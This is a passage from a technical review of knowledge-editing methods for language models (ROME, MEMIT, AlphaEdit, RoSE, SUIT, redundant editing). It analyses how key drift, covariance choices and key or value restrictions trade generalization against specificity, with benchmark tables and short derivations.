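This is the best available evidence that key drift causes failures with rephrased names. The edited weights and v* are the same in both columns, and the adapter had no access to the answer, yet correcting the key recovered 27 of the 39 points that ROME had lost on names used in training. This comparison comes close to testing the effect of replacing k′ with k*. The gain is half as large for new names. The largest improvement that Yan and colleagues highlight, 66.4 points, is for shuffled names that were in the adapter's training data.

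The small gain on reworded prompts also makes sense, because many rewordings don't change the key and leave the adapter nothing to fix.

The adapter helps surprisingly little with long text. On CounterFact, ROME fails on only 10% of prompts with long text, so there is little room for improvement. ZsRE leaves much more room, but the adapter raises ROME's success with unseen long text only from 68.3% to 71.2%. Even with passages from the adapter's training set, the gain is just 4.3 points, compared with 27.9 for rephrased names.

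Most failures after long passages probably have a cause other than the gate staying closed or the projection failing to correct the key. The adapter worked on rephrased names, even though their keys had generally shifted further. One possible cause is that 512 tokens of unrelated text give the last token of the prompt many other tokens to attend to.

The adapter's cost in specificity depends on the model. On Llama-2, the share of related facts left intact falls by at most 1.6 points, the figure in Yan and colleagues' summary. It falls much further on Qwen2-7B:

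| Editor on Qwen2-7B | Unseen rephrased subjects, before | After | Related facts intact, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 62.7 | 75.6 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| MEMIT | 74.8 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 81.8 |
| EMMET | 70.5 | 89.2 | 92.5 | 76.4 |

Although Yan and colleagues call the training contrastive, neither part of the loss includes a key from another subject. Only the gate's threshold protects other subjects, and raising it improves specificity but eventually makes the edit less robust.

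The adapter is also large for a single fact. If the gate and the projection are ordinary two-layer networks, they add about 13 million weights to Llama-2-7B, whereas a rank-one edit needs only about 15,000 numbers. Yan and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, so we don't know whether adapters for many subjects would interfere with one another.

### Replacing the covariance matrix

Liu and colleagues change the detector instead. Their editor, RoSE (Robust Same-subject Editing), makes two changes to MEMIT-Merge's joint edits of several facts about one subject. It replaces C with the identity matrix, which gives the update

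W_new = W + R Kᵀ (I + K Kᵀ)⁻¹,

where K holds the subject's keys and R the required changes in output. It also optimises v* over eight prompt forms for each relation, averaging their gradients before it combines the relations. Liu and colleagues intend the first change to make the edit less sensitive to shifts in the key, and the second to make v* tolerate larger shifts.

| Model, tested with instructions | Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase success | Specificity |
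| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT-Merge | 75.1 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RoSE | 87.3 | 66.9 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT-Merge | 75.4 | 51.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | RoSE | 83.2 | 62.1 | 64.8 |

Removing either change lowered efficacy and paraphrase success, though either change alone still beat MEMIT-Merge. So the extra prompt forms help even when C is kept.

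We can't attribute the rest of the gain to a less sensitive detector, because replacing C with the identity also makes the edit stronger. For one key, the fraction of the edit written at k* is ‖k*‖² / (1 + ‖k*‖²), or 91% if the key's squared length is 10. With its usual C, MEMIT writes about half in one layer. Liu and colleagues could check whether this difference explains the gain by keeping C and lowering its weight until both editors write equally strongly. Their pseudocode also collects the subject's keys "across prompts". If these prompts include questions and instructions, RoSE fits the edit to the kinds of key used in the test.

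RoSE takes 13.1 seconds to make a batch of four edits, compared with 15.0 for MEMIT-Merge, and needs 2.6 GB less memory. Liu and colleagues also built a harder recall test from seven long conversations, with 893 questions about the people in them. RoSE did better than MEMIT-Merge on this test but still scored low. Its word-overlap score was 21.9 on Qwen2.5 and 24.5 on Llama-3.1, compared with 15.9 and 14.4 for MEMIT-Merge.

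### Does the edit need C at all?

Liu and colleagues argue that C is redundant because keys for different subjects are almost perpendicular on average, so even a detector that uses the identity matrix instead of C should ignore other subjects. The specificity scores support this for small edits, where RoSE scores at most half a point below MEMIT-Merge.

The argument is weaker in general. An average near zero is little evidence about close neighbours such as the iPhone 11 and iPhone 16, where edits leaked with or without C. Those leaks show that C is sometimes insufficient, but not that it is unnecessary. C also protects the keys of all tokens, not just those at the ends of names, and in Guo and colleagues' diffusion model, edits made without C disturbed more unrelated text.

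Small cosines can also add up over many edits. In Llama-3.1, keys scaled to length one have an average cosine of 0.11, so at least 11% of their total squared length lies along a single shared direction. At that average, an identity-based edit to the Space Needle leaks about 11% of its edit vector to a typical other subject. If successive edit vectors point in unrelated directions, the total leak after n edits is about 0.11√n times the length of one vector, which is 0.35 after 10 edits and 3.5 after 1,000.

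Liu and colleagues tested at most 40 successive edits. On Llama-3.1, RoSE's overall score fell from 67.3 after 20 edits to 59.2 after 40. On Qwen2.5, where the average cosine is lower, the score was still 64.9 after 40 edits. This fits the calculation, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### Removing what names have in common

The SUIT editor (Subspace Knowledge Edit) removes such shared directions from the key. Park and colleagues collected keys for 10,000 subjects from ParaRel, a dataset of Wikidata facts. They then used singular value decomposition, which ranks perpendicular directions by how much of the keys' total squared length lies along them. With the top directions as the columns of U, the new key is

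k_SUIT = k* − U Uᵀ k*.

SUIT removes some directions from the subject key and uses the reduced key, k_SUIT, in AlphaEdit's update. It does not change the keys at test time. The removed directions account for 40% of the key's squared length in Llama-3 and 60% in GPT-J and Qwen2.5. A detector built from k_SUIT barely responds to anything in those directions.

At the first edited layer, the part of the key that lies in these directions accounted for 46% of AlphaEdit's squared effect on editing prompts and 81% on neighbourhood prompts, compared with 0.35% and 2% for SUIT. So AlphaEdit's projection, computed from Wikipedia, missed the directions through which edits mainly affected similar subjects. This may be because the last tokens of names make up a small part of Wikipedia text, so directions that names share can still look rare.

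SUIT also restricts the value. It searches for two unit vectors, w₁ and w₂, and changes the hidden state h by

δ = (h·w₂ − h·w₁)(w₁ − w₂).

If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, this swaps the components of h along them, with the aim of exchanging the strength of "Paris" with that of "Seattle". The swap is a reflection, so it leaves the length of h unchanged and avoids the very long value vectors that Yan and colleagues found in ROME.

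Park and colleagues tested the two restrictions separately, making 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 in batches of 100:

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| Restricted key only | 96.4 | 77.9 | 74.7 |
| Restricted value only | 99.7 | 83.8 | 44.6 |
| SUIT | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |

Restricting the key raises specificity by almost 44 points and lowers generalization by 11. Adding the value restriction restores generalization, but it's unclear why, since the value restriction alone also lowers it. Park and colleagues describe the part removed from the key as common to all entities, but that part also helps tell names apart. It contained 28% of the total variance in the keys across 5,000 CounterFact subjects. Park and colleagues didn't subtract the average key before the decomposition, so the top directions can include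 some in which names differ a lot.

SUIT's average success on CHED was 93.7%, compared with 91.0% for AlphaEdit and 74.5% for MEMIT. But SUIT's efficacy without a context was already 2.4 points higher than AlphaEdit's. If both tests used the same criterion, adding a context lowered each editor's success rate by about 6 points. That would mean SUIT's edits succeed more often to begin with but are no less sensitive to context.

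SUIT's advantage also shrinks as edits accumulate. After 5,000 edits, its specificity was higher than AlphaEdit's (19.5% vs. 12.8%), but its generalization was lower (58.2% vs. 69.4%).

### Copies in several layers

Redundant editing, a method from He and colleagues, runs ROME separately on several layers of GPT-J, starting from the unedited model each time, and then installs all the edited matrices together. This doesn't correct the key, but if the model looks up a fact too late to use the edited copy in one layer, it may still use a copy in a later layer.

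| Edited layers | Two-step questions, first fact edited | Second fact edited | Average | Specificity | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 | 620.9 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 50.8 | 461.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 | 289.8 |

The accuracy columns come from MQuAKE, and the specificity and fluency columns come from CounterFact. Six copies nearly double the average accuracy, but all of the gain comes from questions whose second fact was edited. He et al. attribute the gain to the model having more routes for combining the two facts.

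Leakage could produce much of the same gain. Suppose an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, and the question asks which country the world's tallest building is in. The correct answer is now "Spain", the object that the edit inserted, so a model that outputs "Spain" too readily will be right without combining any facts. When the edit instead changes the first fact, which building is the tallest, the inserted object is a building but the correct answer is a country. Leakage can't help there, and accuracy on those questions fell by 5 points. Specificity is only 17%, so leakage is a serious possibility. He and colleagues could test for it by asking two-step questions unrelated to the edit and counting how often the inserted object appears in the answers.

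Redundant editing damages neighbours because it writes a full-strength edit in each layer, whereas MEMIT divides one change among its layers. If a neighbour's recalled fraction is 15% in every layer, six layers add about 90% of a complete edit. Redundant editing also brings back the drift between layers that MEMIT avoids within a batch, because ROME estimates every copy's key from the unedited model.

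For edits to the second fact, accuracy on a simple rewording of the question about that fact rose from 79.7% to 91.6%, but accuracy on the unedited first fact fell from 74.9% to 50.1%.

### Why accepting more names costs specificity

For a linear detector, we can calculate the side effects of responding to more versions of a subject. Suppose we require f = 1 for all m versions of the key and otherwise disturb ordinary text as little as possible. Assume all whitened keys have the same length. Let ρ be the normalised whitened similarity between any two versions, and η the similarity between each version and a neighbour's key.

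By symmetry, the best detector adds up the m whitened keys and scales the result. Before scaling, its response to each version is proportional to 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and its response to the neighbour is proportional to mη. After scaling, the neighbour recalls

f = η · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The average of f² over ordinary text grows by the same factor, m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ten versions (m = 10) and ρ = 0.4, the factor is about 2.2. That ρ is roughly the upper end of what Yan and colleagues measured for rephrased names. The effect on ordinary text remains small because its average f² starts at around 1/11,000 in Llama-2-7B.

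The effect on close neighbours is much larger. By the earlier estimate, the passage ending in "Kobe" receives about 35% of an edit to Michael Jordan. If it were that similar to each of ten versions of Jordan's name, it would receive 76% of an edit made to work for all ten. A neighbour as similar to the versions as they are to one another would receive 87%, and this share approaches 100% as the editor adds more versions.

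SUIT's restricted key makes the opposite trade-off, gaining specificity but losing generalization. CoRE handles more contexts with almost no loss of specificity. This is easier to explain if much of its gain comes from v* rather than from a broader detector.

Yan and colleagues' adapter doesn't have this limit because its gate and projection needn't be linear, so in principle it could move the key for "Republic of Slovenia" without moving the key for "Croatia". It still lowered specificity by 16 points with EMMET on Qwen2-7B, but its training data included no neighbours. Adding neighbours' keys to the training set, with a penalty for moving them, would test whether an adapter can make an edit apply to more of the subject's names without also affecting more neighbours.
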